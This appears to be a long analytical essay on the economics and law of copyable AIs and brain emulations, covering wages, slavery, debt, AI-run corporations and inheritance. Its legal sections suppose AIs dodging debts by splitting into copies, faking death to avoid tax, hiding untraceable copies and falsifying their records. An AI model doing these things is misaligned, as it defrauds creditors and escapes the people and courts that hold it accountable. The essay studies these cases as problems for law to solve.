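Few people today would agree to be copied into a life of subsistence. Hanson argues in the 1994 essay that this reluctance would only briefly stop wages from falling. As pay drops, only people who value life even on hard terms keep making copies, and their copies share their values. After many rounds, most workers descend from the few originals with the most extreme values. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, who are the most likely to repay a loan.

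A lineage that is too reluctant to copy itself misses the early profits. Suppose two lineages have a million dollars each in a year when the wage is 30,000. A copy then earns 20,000 after running costs, which equals the price of its hardware. A lineage that spends its million on 50 copies ends the year with 2 million dollars, while one that keeps its money in shares at 10% has 1.1 million. Once the wage falls to 12,000, a copy also returns 10%, and the reluctant lineage stops falling behind in wealth. Selection against reluctance therefore acts mostly while wages are high, though a lineage that never copies itself will remain a tiny part of the population however rich it gets.

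A lineage that loves copying for its own sake makes the opposite mistake. Suppose it puts its million dollars into 50 copies, more than it can find good work for, and they earn an average of 11,000 dollars a year each, a 5% return on their hardware. A more careful lineage makes only ten copies, for jobs that pay 12,000, and puts the other 800,000 dollars into shares that return 10%. If both reinvest everything, after 30 years the first lineage has 4.3 million dollars and the second has 17.4 million. If the careful lineage always keeps a fifth of its wealth in copies, it also has more copies than the first after about 35 years.

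Hanson concludes that selection favors lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their wealth, whether they invest in copies, skills or rest. This selection removes spending that doesn't pay for itself, but it doesn't make copies as poor as possible. It also acts on patience and willingness to take risks, including the risk that a new copy will fail and have to shut down.

This part of the argument is more speculative than the part about the break-even wage. It requires lineages to keep their property through many rounds of copying, reinvest what they earn, and have stable values. Hanson himself expects members of a million-copy family to try hard to be different from one another.

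### Would the copies own anything?

Caplan accepts that wages for intelligent machines would fall to subsistence but rejects much of the rest. One objection is that humans would pick docile people to copy and would treat the copies as slaves. Caplan (2016) reasons as follows:

1. Most humans would not see emulations as human, and neither would the law.
2. Humans would at first control whose brains to copy and in what conditions the copies wake up.
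3. Apart from morality and law, the only thing that keeps a selfish employer from using slavery is poor information about what each worker can do.
4. Copying solves that problem. An employer can threaten a few dozen copies, see how much they produce, and demand the same from all the others.
5. Human control would last, because kind treatment costs more as the economy grows and docile workers do not rebel.

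In another post, Caplan says a docile slave is more profitable than a defiant one because the owner saves the cost of terrorizing it (Econlib 2016). He doubts that emulations would be conscious and, assuming they aren't, considers this a wonderful future for humans.

If Caplan is right, emulations would own nothing. The wage calculation would still hold, since in Hanson's growth model it doesn't matter whether machines own themselves. But the early profits would go to humans, and selection would favor the lineages that humans found most useful instead of those that managed their own money best.

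Hanson replies in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Total control benefited owners most in simple work such as picking cotton. In complex jobs, motivation matters more and sabotage is easier, so owners often let slaves keep part of their earnings. Hanson expects ordinary debt would serve investors about as well as slavery. On docility, he writes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the same blog, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

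In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, Caplan answers that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. In a comment on Caplan's five-step post, Peter McCluskey argues that a slave workforce of emulations would be hard to manage, because they might run so fast that an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their time.

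For minds that closely resemble human ones, Hanson has the better evidence, because he draws on a broad historical record and the opposing case rests on one weapons program. But his claim that low wages make slavery unprofitable is weaker. If the wage is 12,000 dollars a year, the owner of an enslaved copy gets only the normal return on its hardware, but at 50,000 dollars the owner gets an extra 38,000 a year. The temptation to deny copies their earnings would therefore be greatest at the beginning, before wages had fallen, when legislatures and courts were deciding what rights copies should have.

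Caplan also objects that average income can be close to subsistence while every human is well off. Suppose an economy has 100 humans who each receive 100,000 dollars a year from capital, and 10,000 copies who each earn 12,000. The average income is about 12,900 dollars. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan sums this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who expected growing populations to become richer. Hanson agrees that the humans could be rich if they own enough besides their ability to work.

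### From emulations to AI with designed preferences

In a 2012 talk, Hanson predicted rapid population growth and falling wages for any machine that can replace workers and be copied. His predictions about gossip, love and personality apply only to emulations.

The break-even wage and the loan for hardware work the same way for AI. The lawyer's question about whether a life is worth living may not apply at all. An emulation has already formed its answer during its human life, so investors have to search for people who will accept low pay. Developers choose an AI's preferences in training and could make it content from the start with pay that only covers its running cost. Wages could then fall to the break-even level without the many rounds of selection that Hanson describes.

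AI would also save the hardware time that emulated workers spend resting. In the Gizmodo interview, Hanson calculates that an emulation that works for 8 hours and rests for 16 needs three times as much hardware per hour of work as a copy that works for 8 hours and then ends. He therefore expects most emulated workers to be short-lived copies. An AI that never tires could make the same saving with a copy that lasts for years.

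Selection among lineages would still operate, but it would have to change preferences less and could change them faster. Hanson thought emulations' values could change only as fast as people's values change with age or in extreme circumstances. A developer can change an AI's preferences by retraining it and copy the result the same day.

Caplan's prediction of docility is also more plausible for AI than for emulations, since nobody needs to find a docile human to scan. Caplan expects the difference between the two technologies to be modest, because humans would choose robot-like people to emulate (Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*). Developers could in principle also use their control over an AI's preferences to keep wages up, by training it to refuse to copy itself for less than 40,000 dollars a year. That would work only if every developer did the same, because a single capable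 AI without the restriction could make enough copies of itself to fill every job in the trade.

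## Contracts and debts when one party becomes many

An AI that owes money could try to escape its creditors by copying itself, leaving the debts with one copy and the assets with the other. Suppose it owns $1,000,000 in shares and owes $900,000. After the split, one copy has the shares, and the other has the debts and nothing to pay them with. If the law accepted this, the two copies together would gain $900,000 and the creditors would lose the same amount.

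The law could prevent this by making debts follow assets, though a copy could still leave and take only the AI's skills. No court has faced such a case, so the evidence comes from legal proposals and from experience with companies, which can already divide themselves cheaply.

### Four rules for the same debt

The outcome depends on who owes the 900,000 dollars after the split:

| Who owes the debt | What creditors can collect | What a copy with no money owes |
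|---|---|---|
| Only the original | 0 | 0 |
| Every copy, for the whole sum | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Whoever received assets, up to their value | 900,000 | 0 |
| A registered company above the copies | 900,000 | 0 |

If only the original owes the debt, the copy keeps the shares and the creditors get nothing. The original goes bankrupt, but it may not mind if it cares more about the lineage's wealth than its own. Lenders would pass the loss on to honest borrowers. A lender that wants a 5% return, and expects one AI in ten to split and pay nothing, has to charge everyone about 16.7%. Lenders could protect themselves by taking the shares as security, but somebody whom the AI has injured has no chance to do so. The rule also requires a way to tell the original from the copy. If the AI can choose which instance counts as the original, it will choose the one with no assets. The rule does ensure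 that no copy starts out owing money that somebody else borrowed.

If every copy owes the whole sum, which lawyers call joint and several liability, creditors can sue whichever copy has money, up to a total of 900,000 dollars. This protects creditors but is hard on the copies. Nine penniless copies made to draft contracts would each owe 900,000 dollars on their first day, and anyone who lent to them later would have to compete with the old creditors for the copies' earnings. It would be worse if the rule also covered debts from after the split. One of ten copies, or a thief who had stolen one, could then borrow and spend 500,000 dollars, and the other nine would pay 450,000 if all ten shared the bill equally.

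If liability follows assets, the copy with the shares has to pay the 900,000 dollars and a copy without assets owes nothing, so the lineage gains nothing from the split. The rule's weakness is that an AI's most valuable asset may be its skill. Suppose an AI owns only 100,000 dollars in shares, owes 900,000 and earns 60,000 a year, and its creditors were counting on those earnings. It makes a copy that takes no shares, and then the original stops working. The creditors collect 100,000 dollars while the copy earns 60,000 a year free of debt. Human bankruptcy can have a similar effect, since a bankrupt lawyer may still practice law, but a court supervises the process and nobody can go through it every week. The law could count skill as an asset that the copy received, but then nearly every copy would start in debt.

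If the debtor is a registered company and the copies only work for it, copying doesn't change what the company owns or owes. The AI would have to move the shares to a second company to escape the debt.

Bostrom and Shulman compare copies to the earlier and later stages of one person, and note that two copies may be more closely related than a person is to their own distant past. This supports holding each copy to debts from before the split, because each is a later stage of the AI that borrowed. It doesn't support making one copy pay what another borrowed afterward, since neither is a later stage of the other. The comparison also doesn't address the main difficulty. A person has only one stage at a time, so the fifty-year-old who owes the debts also has the savings, but copies exist at the same time, and one may owe debts while another has the savings.

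### Promises that cannot be divided

Ten copies could split a debt equally, but not an exclusive job. Hanson assumes that the original keeps whatever is unique, including its job. This assumption works well enough for benefits, because the employer still has one employee and pays one salary while the copy looks for work elsewhere. It works badly for restrictions, because a copy can do what the original promised not to do.

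Suppose a bank pays an AI extra to work for nobody else. The AI then makes a copy, which has the same training and knows the first bank's methods, and the copy joins a rival bank. The original has kept its promise, but the first bank has lost the exclusivity it paid for. If the promise also bound the copy, the bank would keep two workers off the market for the price of one, and the copy could not work in its own trade. The bank would do better to forbid copies in the contract or agree in advance on a payment for each one.

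A duty of confidentiality has to bind every copy that remembers the secret. Otherwise the original could keep silent while a copy sold the information. Even if every copy is bound, copying makes a leak more likely. If each holder of the secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, ten holders have about a 9.6% chance of at least one leak. Unlike a human employee, an AI can start a copy from a memory record with the secret removed.

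A software license for one user raises a different problem, since two copies may try to use the program at once. Software sellers already offer licenses that limit how many people use a program at the same time, whoever they are. Under such a license, ten copies could take turns and the seller would still get what it bargained for. A license for a named user would require deciding which copy counts as that user.

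### Lending to a whole family

A copy that borrows money to buy its hardware might refuse to repay the loan, so lenders need a way to discourage default. Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could refuse to lend to any copy if another member of its family had purposely defaulted. Suppose a family has 1,000 copies, each with a hardware loan of 20,000 dollars. A copy that defaults gains at most 20,000 dollars, but if access to credit is worth 500 dollars a year to each of the others, together they lose about 500,000 dollars a year. The others therefore have a strong reason to watch one another, or to pay off the defaulter's loan themselves.

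The word "purposely" matters because some copies will fail through bad luck. If each copy has a 1% chance a year of doing so, a family of 1,000 can expect ten failures a year, and would get through a year without any about once in 23,000 years. A lender that punished every failure would soon have no large families left to lend to. Lenders would therefore have to tell deliberate defaults from unlucky ones, and a copy that planned to default would try to make it look like bad luck.

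Refusing credit also requires records that borrowers cannot change. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite a model by Harry Pei in which people can manipulate records of their own behavior. In this model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived participants, though it can sometimes survive among those with medium-length lives. This is a problem for lenders, because a lineage could last indefinitely. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should be blacklisted forever.

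Hanson also suggests lending to the family as a whole. A lender would make one loan of 20 million dollars instead of 1,000 small ones, and would not care which copy held the money. If ten copies failed, the other 990 would each pay about 200 dollars more. Moving assets from one copy to another would no longer help the family escape the debt. Hanson notes that the law would have to allow these arrangements.

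A footnote in the essay applies the same idea to wrongdoing. Hanson thinks holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does would be workable, though perhaps not the best rule. Where the punishment is a fine, the family could use insurance so that no copy depended on how the others behaved. In the example, each copy would pay 200 dollars a year into a fund to cover the ten expected failures.

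The fund works only if failures are mostly independent. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake, so their errors do not average out. If a shared flaw ruined all 1,000 copies in the same month, they would owe $20 million, but the fund would hold only $200,000. The family would need an outside insurer that also covered many unrelated lineages, and the insurer would want to know how alike the copies were.

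### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues doubt that courts could tell which AIs belong to a family and which member acted, as family-wide liability requires. In their example of the household assistant with seventeen copies, the copies and AIs from several other firms use a defense contractor's network without permission. When investigators ask who did it, some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody admits to controlling the one that approved the connection.

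The article separates finding the human behind an AI's action from finding which AIs act together as one agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing the human will often not be enough, because the human could not have predicted or prevented what the AI did. They say the law will also have to give AIs a reason to behave, by threatening resources the AIs need for their goals.

They illustrate the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, and the law has to treat the twins separately. But if each twin is equally happy whichever of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it, so the law has to punish both. The AI in the opening example behaves like the twins in the second case.

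Shared origin is a poor guide to whether copies should be liable for each other's obligations. Ten copies that all want a certain charity to prosper are effectively one agent, but if each wants to be the one who runs it, they are rivals, even though their goals are worded identically. A court cannot easily observe which kind of goal an AI has.

Arbel and colleagues' answer is the registered company that AIs would run and humans would own. They call it an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, and it would work as follows:

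1. One or more identifiable humans register the A-corp. Besides holding property, it can make contracts and go to court in its own name.
2. The owners give an AI manager a secret digital key. Anything signed with the key counts as an act of the A-corp.
3. The manager can give other AIs narrower permissions, such as the power to spend up to 100 dollars.
4. A bank or supplier checks each signature, and the limits on it, against a public registry.
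5. If the A-corp breaks a contract or injures someone, a court can take its property.

Creditors could then hold liable an entity that outlasts any particular AI. Even if every instance that took part in a deal disappeared, the A-corp would still owe the money. It could not avoid the debt by arguing that a copy had misused its permission to sign, because the law would recognize only the A-corp. A new copy would get no assets unless the manager chose to share them. In the opening example, the A-corp would own 1,000,000 dollars and owe 900,000 both before and after the copying.

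Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to solve the problem of hidden goals without anyone having to find out what an AI's goals are. An A-corp would own the computing power that its AIs run on, so a manager that lost the assets could no longer operate. A sensible manager would therefore give full control only to AIs that shared its goals. If a manager carelessly let in rivals, they would spend the money and the A-corp would go bankrupt. Over time, the surviving A-corps would each behave like one agent. This prediction rests on an analogy with human firms. The article also links to a simulation in which language models adjust their behavior as legal penalties change. The simulation shows that penalties can influence the models, but not that they would sort themselves into stable companies.

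An A-corp belongs to humans, who could take all its profits as dividends and close it, so it does not own property as fully as a copyable AI owner would. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let its AIs spend some of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

Their default is limited liability, so owners can lose what they invested but usually not their other property. They argue that this would encourage people to register, and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would not deter any. But if an A-corp with 100,000 dollars does 5 million dollars of damage, its victims bear most of the loss unless a court finds a reason to hold the owners liable.

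Arbel and colleagues argue that registration would eventually have to be compulsory. A careful bank might refuse to deal with an unregistered AI, but a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has no such choice. Some customers would also prefer not to know whom they were dealing with. Their proposal would therefore require AIs to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that the AIs had done so.

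The article also considers the objection that A-corps would accumulate wealth until AIs controlled much of the economy. It replies that the returns from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and these taxes might discourage work less than taxes on people do, since AIs may not value leisure. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical industries or limit an A-corp's size according to its record. These remedies depend on humans keeping control of government while AIs control much of the tax base, which people who raise the objection doubt would happen.

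A more immediate worry is that AIs would multiply A-corps as easily as they multiply themselves. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues reply that each new A-corp would have registration and capital costs, and that too many would get in the way of business. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a fair answer to the fear of one company per copy, but an AI that wants to separate a million dollars from its debts needs only one extra company.

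### How companies have used the same trick

Human owners already put risky business into separate companies, and the law usually allows it. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so banks often ask the parent for a guarantee before lending to the subsidiary, but people injured in accidents have no chance to ask for one.

*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, shows how far an owner can divide a business without becoming personally liable. A taxi hit a pedestrian, who sued a man said to control ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that dividing a fleet this way was not enough to make the man pay personally. The pedestrian would have had to show something more, such as that the man moved money in and out of the companies as if it were his own. When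 a court does hold an owner liable for a company's debts, lawyers call it piercing the corporate veil.

The split in the opening example would be harder to defend, because it moves assets away from creditors who already have a claim. English law has let creditors challenge such transfers since 1571. In the United States, most states have some version of a model law now called the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act. Creditors can undo a transfer if the debtor meant to defraud them. Whatever the motive, they can generally also undo it if the debtor received too little in return and could not pay its debts afterward. If an AI gave a copy 1,000,000 dollars for nothing and kept debts of 900,000, its creditors could undo the transfer on either ground.

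Existing law comes close to making liability follow assets, but creditors have to find the copy and sue it in time, usually within about four years. If the copy has already bought hardware from an honest seller, the seller keeps the money and the creditors can only pursue the hardware. Creditors also depend on the law treating the split as a transfer from one person to another, and Texas company law shows that it might not. It lets a company divide into two and assign its assets and debts between them as it likes, which is called a divisional merger. The statute says that the assets pass to the new companies without any transfer having occurred, which gives those companies an argument against creditors who want to undo the division of assets.

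Johnson & Johnson used this procedure in October 2021, when it faced tens of thousands of lawsuits claiming that its talc powder caused cancer. Its consumer subsidiary divided in two. One successor, LTL Management, received the talc liabilities, and the other received the business, including brands such as Tylenol. LTL filed for bankruptcy within days, which paused the lawsuits.

The case closely resembles that of a copying AI, except that Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company promised to cover LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, about 61.5 billion dollars. The promise answered the charge that Johnson & Johnson had left its victims with a company that couldn't pay them, but it also undermined the bankruptcy. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because a company with that much money behind it was not in financial distress. LTL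 filed again, and a judge dismissed the second case in July 2023. Another subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in Texas, where a judge rejected its plan in March 2025, partly because of how lawyers had collected the claimants' votes.

Johnson & Johnson then returned to the ordinary courts. In July 2026 it agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer lawsuits (Claims Journal, *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims*, 2026). The agreement depends on at least 95% of the remaining claimants taking part (Tribune Chronicle, *Johnson & Johnson agrees to $5.5 billion talc settlement*, 2026).

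Johnson & Johnson's attempts to settle through bankruptcy failed, but the appeals court did not hold that the division was unlawful. It objected that LTL, the subsidiary holding the claims, had too much money to need bankruptcy. That objection would not help the creditors of an AI copy with no money. Claimants also waited almost five years between the division and the settlement, although everyone knew where the company was and that it could pay. An AI could divide itself in minutes and run the richer copy in another country, where creditors might find it harder to reach.

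### When nobody can trace the copy

All of these remedies fail if creditors cannot connect the copy to the AI that borrowed. Fagan says that courts can hold a spun-off business responsible for its creator's obligations, or the reverse, as long as a connection between them is visible. The article describes how that connection could be missing. An owner might lose control of an AI that carries no identifying information, an AI might create another that carries none, or someone might deliberately build an untraceable AI that collects its pay through an anonymous cryptocurrency account.

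Debtors benefit most from AIs that are made untraceable on purpose. An untraceable AI looks like an independent contractor, so its maker can secretly receive its profits while avoiding paying for the accidents it causes. Fagan points out that giving AIs legal personhood would not solve this, because an AI that owned property could make untraceable AIs of its own. The AI in the opening example could send its million dollars to an untraceable copy and tell its creditors that the money was gone.

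Under Fagan's rule, an untraceable AI generally goes to whoever first takes control of it, so that it would have an owner who can pay its taxes and be held responsible for the harm it does. For an AI in the cloud, taking control means gaining decrypted access. The cloud company gets no priority, because it did nothing to attract the AI and has no more reason than anyone else to put it to good use. If the AI is on a private server that no outsider can reach, it belongs to the server's owner.

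This remedy was designed for AI as property, and it works poorly when the AI is an owner that can copy itself. If a maker owns what it makes, every traceable copy belongs to the AI that made it, and creditors could seize the copy along with the shares. An untraceable copy would belong to whoever captured it, even if it had been managing its own money for years. Arbel and colleagues avoid this by having humans own the company and giving the AIs inside it no legal identity.

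Capture also leaves open what happens to the AI's old debts. If they pass to the captor, nobody will want to capture an AI that is worth 100,000 dollars and owes 900,000, unless the government pays a bounty of more than 800,000. If capture cancels the debts, a lineage could escape them by hiding a copy and arranging for a friend to capture it.

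## Inheritance when the owner need not die

An owner that can restore itself from a backup could keep a fortune for centuries without leaving it to anyone. Property law has never had to deal with such an individual, and it relies on death more than most people realize. No AI has left an estate, so the evidence comes from present law and from the history of monasteries, trusts and other owners that outlived their founders.

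### What death does to property

When a person dies, their property passes to new owners, the government may collect a tax, and a large fortune often splits among several heirs. An owner that never died would avoid both the tax and the split. The United States taxes estates at 40% above an exemption, which is 15 million dollars per person in 2026. If a woman dies with 100 million dollars in shares, her estate owes 34 million, and her three children get 22 million each. Ignoring the exemption, a 40% tax every 30 years costs a family about as much as a yearly tax of 1.7% on its wealth.

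Her death also cancels the income tax on the 90 million dollars her shares had gained, which she never paid because she never sold them. In EconoFact's *Taxing the Great Wealth Transfer* (2026), the economist John Sabelhaus explains that the heirs will never pay it either, since the law treats the shares as if the heirs had bought them at their value on the day she died. An owner that never died would not get this relief. If it sold its shares and paid 20% on the gain, it would owe 18 million dollars and keep 82 million, while the family keeps 66 million.

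With a smaller fortune, the undying owner does worse than a family that inherits. If shares bought for 1 million dollars are now worth 10 million, the family owes neither estate tax nor capital gains tax and keeps the full 10 million, while an undying owner that sells keeps 8.2 million.

Some contracts end at death because nobody else can perform them, such as a promise to paint a portrait. Others, such as a pension for life, last as long as a person lives. At 5% interest, a pension of 10,000 dollars a year is worth about 125,000 dollars if the holder lives another 20 years and 200,000 dollars if the holder lives forever. In many countries, copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so if the law let an AI be an author, its copyrights might never expire.

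### Backups and heirs

Suppose an AI with the same 100 million dollars copies itself at noon and deletes the original at midnight. The copy owes 34 million dollars in estate tax if it is an heir, but nothing if it is the same owner continuing. Hanson describes backups as near immortality for those who can afford them, which assumes that the restored mind is the same person.

Some philosophers hold that a person continues wherever their memories and aims continue, while others hold that they must keep the same body. The bodily view has absurd results for an AI, because an owner that replaced its hardware every five years would die and owe estate tax each time. The law would therefore probably treat a sole successor as the same owner, even one restored from an old backup. An AI restored from a ten-year-old backup would remember none of the last decade's contracts, but a person with amnesia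 still owns their house and owes their mortgage.

This rule would also stop an AI from faking its death to avoid tax. An AI with 10 million dollars in shares would otherwise have a reason to count as dead just before selling them, because its copy would inherit the shares and could sell them without owing tax on the earlier gain.

The memory view gives no single answer when two copies run at once. Both continue the original equally well, but they are two individuals, so they cannot both be the one owner. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity is not what matters in survival. Even if he is right, a court still has to decide which copy can sell the original's property.

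The problem could arise by accident if a data center lost contact with an AI, a trustee restored a backup, and the original came back online a week later. When missing people return after a court has declared them dead, they can typically recover whatever their heirs still hold, but not what honest buyers have bought. A restored backup, however, would claim to be the owner, not an heir.

An AI could register in advance which instance keeps its property if two are running. Both copies would remember agreeing to this. Splitting the property equally would be simple but less safe, because a thief who started a stolen backup could then claim 50 million dollars.

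It is unclear whether money given to a living copy counts as a taxable gift, since nobody can make a gift to themselves. Suppose an AI with 30 million dollars makes one copy and gives it half. If this is a gift, it uses up the original's 15 million dollar exemption. If the original ever shut down for good, 6 million dollars in tax would then be due on its remaining 15 million. If the law treats the two as separate owners but doesn't count the split as a transfer, each has 15 million dollars and a full exemption, so neither would owe tax. Calling it a gift is therefore the better rule, but American law ignores gifts of up to 19,000 dollars a year to each recipient, so an AI with 1,000 copies could still move 19 million dollars a year tax-free.

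A paused AI has almost no running cost, and its investments can keep growing. One million dollars growing at 5% a year becomes about 131 million in a century. But American states take custody of bank accounts after a few years without contact from the owner, and a squatter can eventually gain title to land if nobody objects. The AI would therefore need a trustee or a running copy to look after its property. It would also need someone to restart it, and anyone who stood to inherit would have a reason to leave it paused.

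If the last copy of an AI is deleted without leaving a will, its creditors are paid first. The rest of a human's estate would go to relatives, or to the state if there were none. Other copies might count as relatives, but in this case none remain. The developer could claim to inherit as the AI's parent, but allowing this would give developers a motive to delete rich AIs. If the state takes the property, it will need a deadline for claims, since someone may find a backup years later.

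### Why old fortunes broke up

Estate taxes have reduced fortunes only fairly recently. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that family fortunes have stayed limited partly because someone periodically spent them lavishly. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell adds that foundations also spent what their founders had saved. If machines did all the work, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back, so the essay predicts that people will use trusts to restrict their heirs' spending, which an owner that never died would not need to do.

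Another explanation, from Patel, is that heirs could not easily invest in the whole economy. Most of the value created now comes from what was a small part of the economy a century ago, and a family that missed that part saw its wealth stagnate. Patel suggests that the Rockefellers would be trillionaires if their wealth had kept pace with the economy, which is a little high. John D. Rockefeller had roughly 900 million dollars in 1913, a bit over 2% of American output, and the same share today would be about 700 billion. Index funds now let anyone buy a stake in every large public company, but they exclude private firms, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell.

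Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who took part in the same interview, replies that rich people eventually spend their money or give it away. He says they want admiration as well as money, and points to industrialists who built libraries. Patel answers that they did so because they were going to die. Imas largely agrees. He says that living forever would change much of the story, and that someone who valued accumulation for its own sake would behave as Patel fears.

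Imas's reply is therefore good evidence about mortals but only weak evidence about owners that can copy themselves. Trammell cites research suggesting that people had meant to spend about half of what they leave to heirs, but died first. An owner that never died would leave no such surplus. Developers might also train an AI never to tire of accumulating wealth, though they could equally train it to want only a modest amount.

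An owner that never dies can still lose its fortune. If each year it has a 1% chance of losing everything, through a bad bet, a decision to give it all away or confiscation, it has a 13% chance of still being rich after 200 years.

### Church land

In medieval England, lords earned income when landholders died. The heir paid the lord a fee to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord controlled the land for years, and if there was no heir, the land returned to the lord (escheat). Monasteries never died, so a lord lost all of this income once a monastery acquired the land.

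Edward I tried to stop these transfers in 1279. The *Statute of Mortmain*, as published by the Internet History Sourcebooks Project, states that lords were losing their escheats and that services meant for the defense of the realm had been withdrawn. It forbade anyone to transfer land into mortmain, which means "dead hand", under penalty of forfeiture. The immediate lord had a year to seize the land, the next lord up then had six months, and after that the king could take it.

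In practice, monasteries could buy permission. According to an 1860 volume of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, corporations needed a royal license so that the king would not lose his dues to tenants who could never die. In France, such licenses became an important source of revenue for the Crown, according to New Advent, an online Catholic reference work. The fee, collected at purchase, replaced some of the dues a government would otherwise have collected when an owner died.

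The statute did not break up the land the Church already owned. History News Network's *How England's Worst King Spawned Capitalism* reports an estimate that the Church, including its 825 monasteries, still owned nearly a third of the land in England and Wales just before 1536. Henry VIII then closed the monasteries and took their land.

Before Henry VIII confiscated their land, the English monasteries had not lost it through poor investment or overspending, partly because the monks had so little freedom to sell. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, note that monastic land could not be sold before the closures, which created a market for it. An AI owner that can copy itself would be free to sell its land, but a government could confiscate its property as Henry did.

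### Trusts that outlive their founders

Families have also tried to keep their property in the family forever. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) traces these attempts to an English statute of 1285, which let a landowner pass land down the family line without end. Judges later allowed the current holder to escape this restriction by deliberately losing a staged lawsuit. Families found new methods, and in the late seventeenth century the courts developed the rule against perpetuities. The classic rule requires every interest in the property to become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, puts the resulting limit on trusts at about 100 years.

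By the end of the twentieth century, nearly two-thirds of American jurisdictions had loosened or repealed the rule. Cronan attributes this partly to competition among states for trust business. A 1986 tax change also encouraged repeal. Congress began taxing gifts that skip a generation but exempted a limited sum. Money placed in a perpetual trust under that exemption can support one generation after another without incurring the 40% estate tax each time. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) argues that before 1986 the wealthy had little reason to want such trusts, even in the three states that already allowed them.

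Lawyers and trust companies also gain from a client that lasts for generations, as the legal review site Jotwell points out. Over 200 years, a fund that earns 5% a year and pays them 1% of its value in annual fees ends up with about 85% less than one that pays no fees. Most perpetual trusts are less than 40 years old, so nobody knows how many will survive bad trustees, family lawsuits and new taxes.

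Even where the rule against perpetuities survives, it would not restrict a copyable owner that keeps its own property, because the rule limits how long the dead can control property that others will own. AI personhood could also weaken the rule for humans. Courts measure the time limit by human lives. If an AI's life counted too, a family could create a practically permanent trust by setting it to last until 21 years after the AI's death.

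People have long worried about funds like these. Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) describes a trust that a New York lawyer set up for Hartwick College in the 1930s, to mature in 2936. A newspaper warned in 1961 that the trust's compound interest could shatter the nation's financial structure. According to the post, the trust might be enormous and still be small relative to the economy, depending on whether interest rates exceed economic growth.

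### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin ran the best-documented experiment in leaving money to grow. When he died in 1790, he left 1,000 pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. After 100 years, each city was to spend about three-quarters of its fund on public works. The rest was to grow for another century and then go to the city and its state.

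If none of it is spent, 1,000 pounds earning 5% a year grows to 17.3 million pounds in 200 years, or 77 million dollars at the exchange rate of the original gift. Franklin forecast only 4.06 million pounds per city, about 18 million dollars, because of the planned spending. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares the forecast of 36 million dollars for the two cities together with the 6.5 million that the funds held in 1991.

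| Dollars | Forecast per city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gift | 4,444 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
| Fund before the first payout | 582,000 | 431,000 (1894) | 172,000 (1907) |
| First payout | 444,000 | 329,000 | 133,000 |
| Final value | 18,000,000 | 4,600,000 | 2,000,000 |

Taxes explain little of the shortfall, since both gifts were charitable. Franklin also hoped to avoid fees by having public-spirited citizens manage the money without pay. The Philadelphia managers failed to collect the debts. An 1837 city report, reproduced in *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, found that 19 of the 112 current borrowers had paid back nothing, some after as long as 34 years. The deadline for suing may have passed on 58 of the loans. Philadelphia's fund earned about 3.2% a year up to 1907.

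Boston did better by largely giving up on Franklin's plan. According to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), qualified borrowers became scarce, and from 1827 the managers put most of the money with a life insurance company. The fund earned about 4.5% a year up to 1894. BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017) reports that a Boston banker credited the city's lead over Philadelphia to keeping politicians out. But figures in Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* imply that Philadelphia's remaining money then earned almost 5% a year until 1990, while Boston's earned about 4%.

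Boston's later investments were too cautious. Between 1959 and 1991 its fund grew 2.9-fold while American consumer prices rose 4.7-fold, so the fund lost more than a third of its purchasing power. American shares grew more than twentyfold over the same period, counting dividends. At the end, three-quarters of the fund was in loans and the rest in Treasury bills and cash, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993).

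Planned spending also greatly reduced the fund. If Boston had kept the 329,000 dollars it paid out in 1894 and earned the same return on it, the fund would have ended with almost 20 million dollars instead of 4.6 million. The rest of the shortfall from 77 million is due to returns below 5%.

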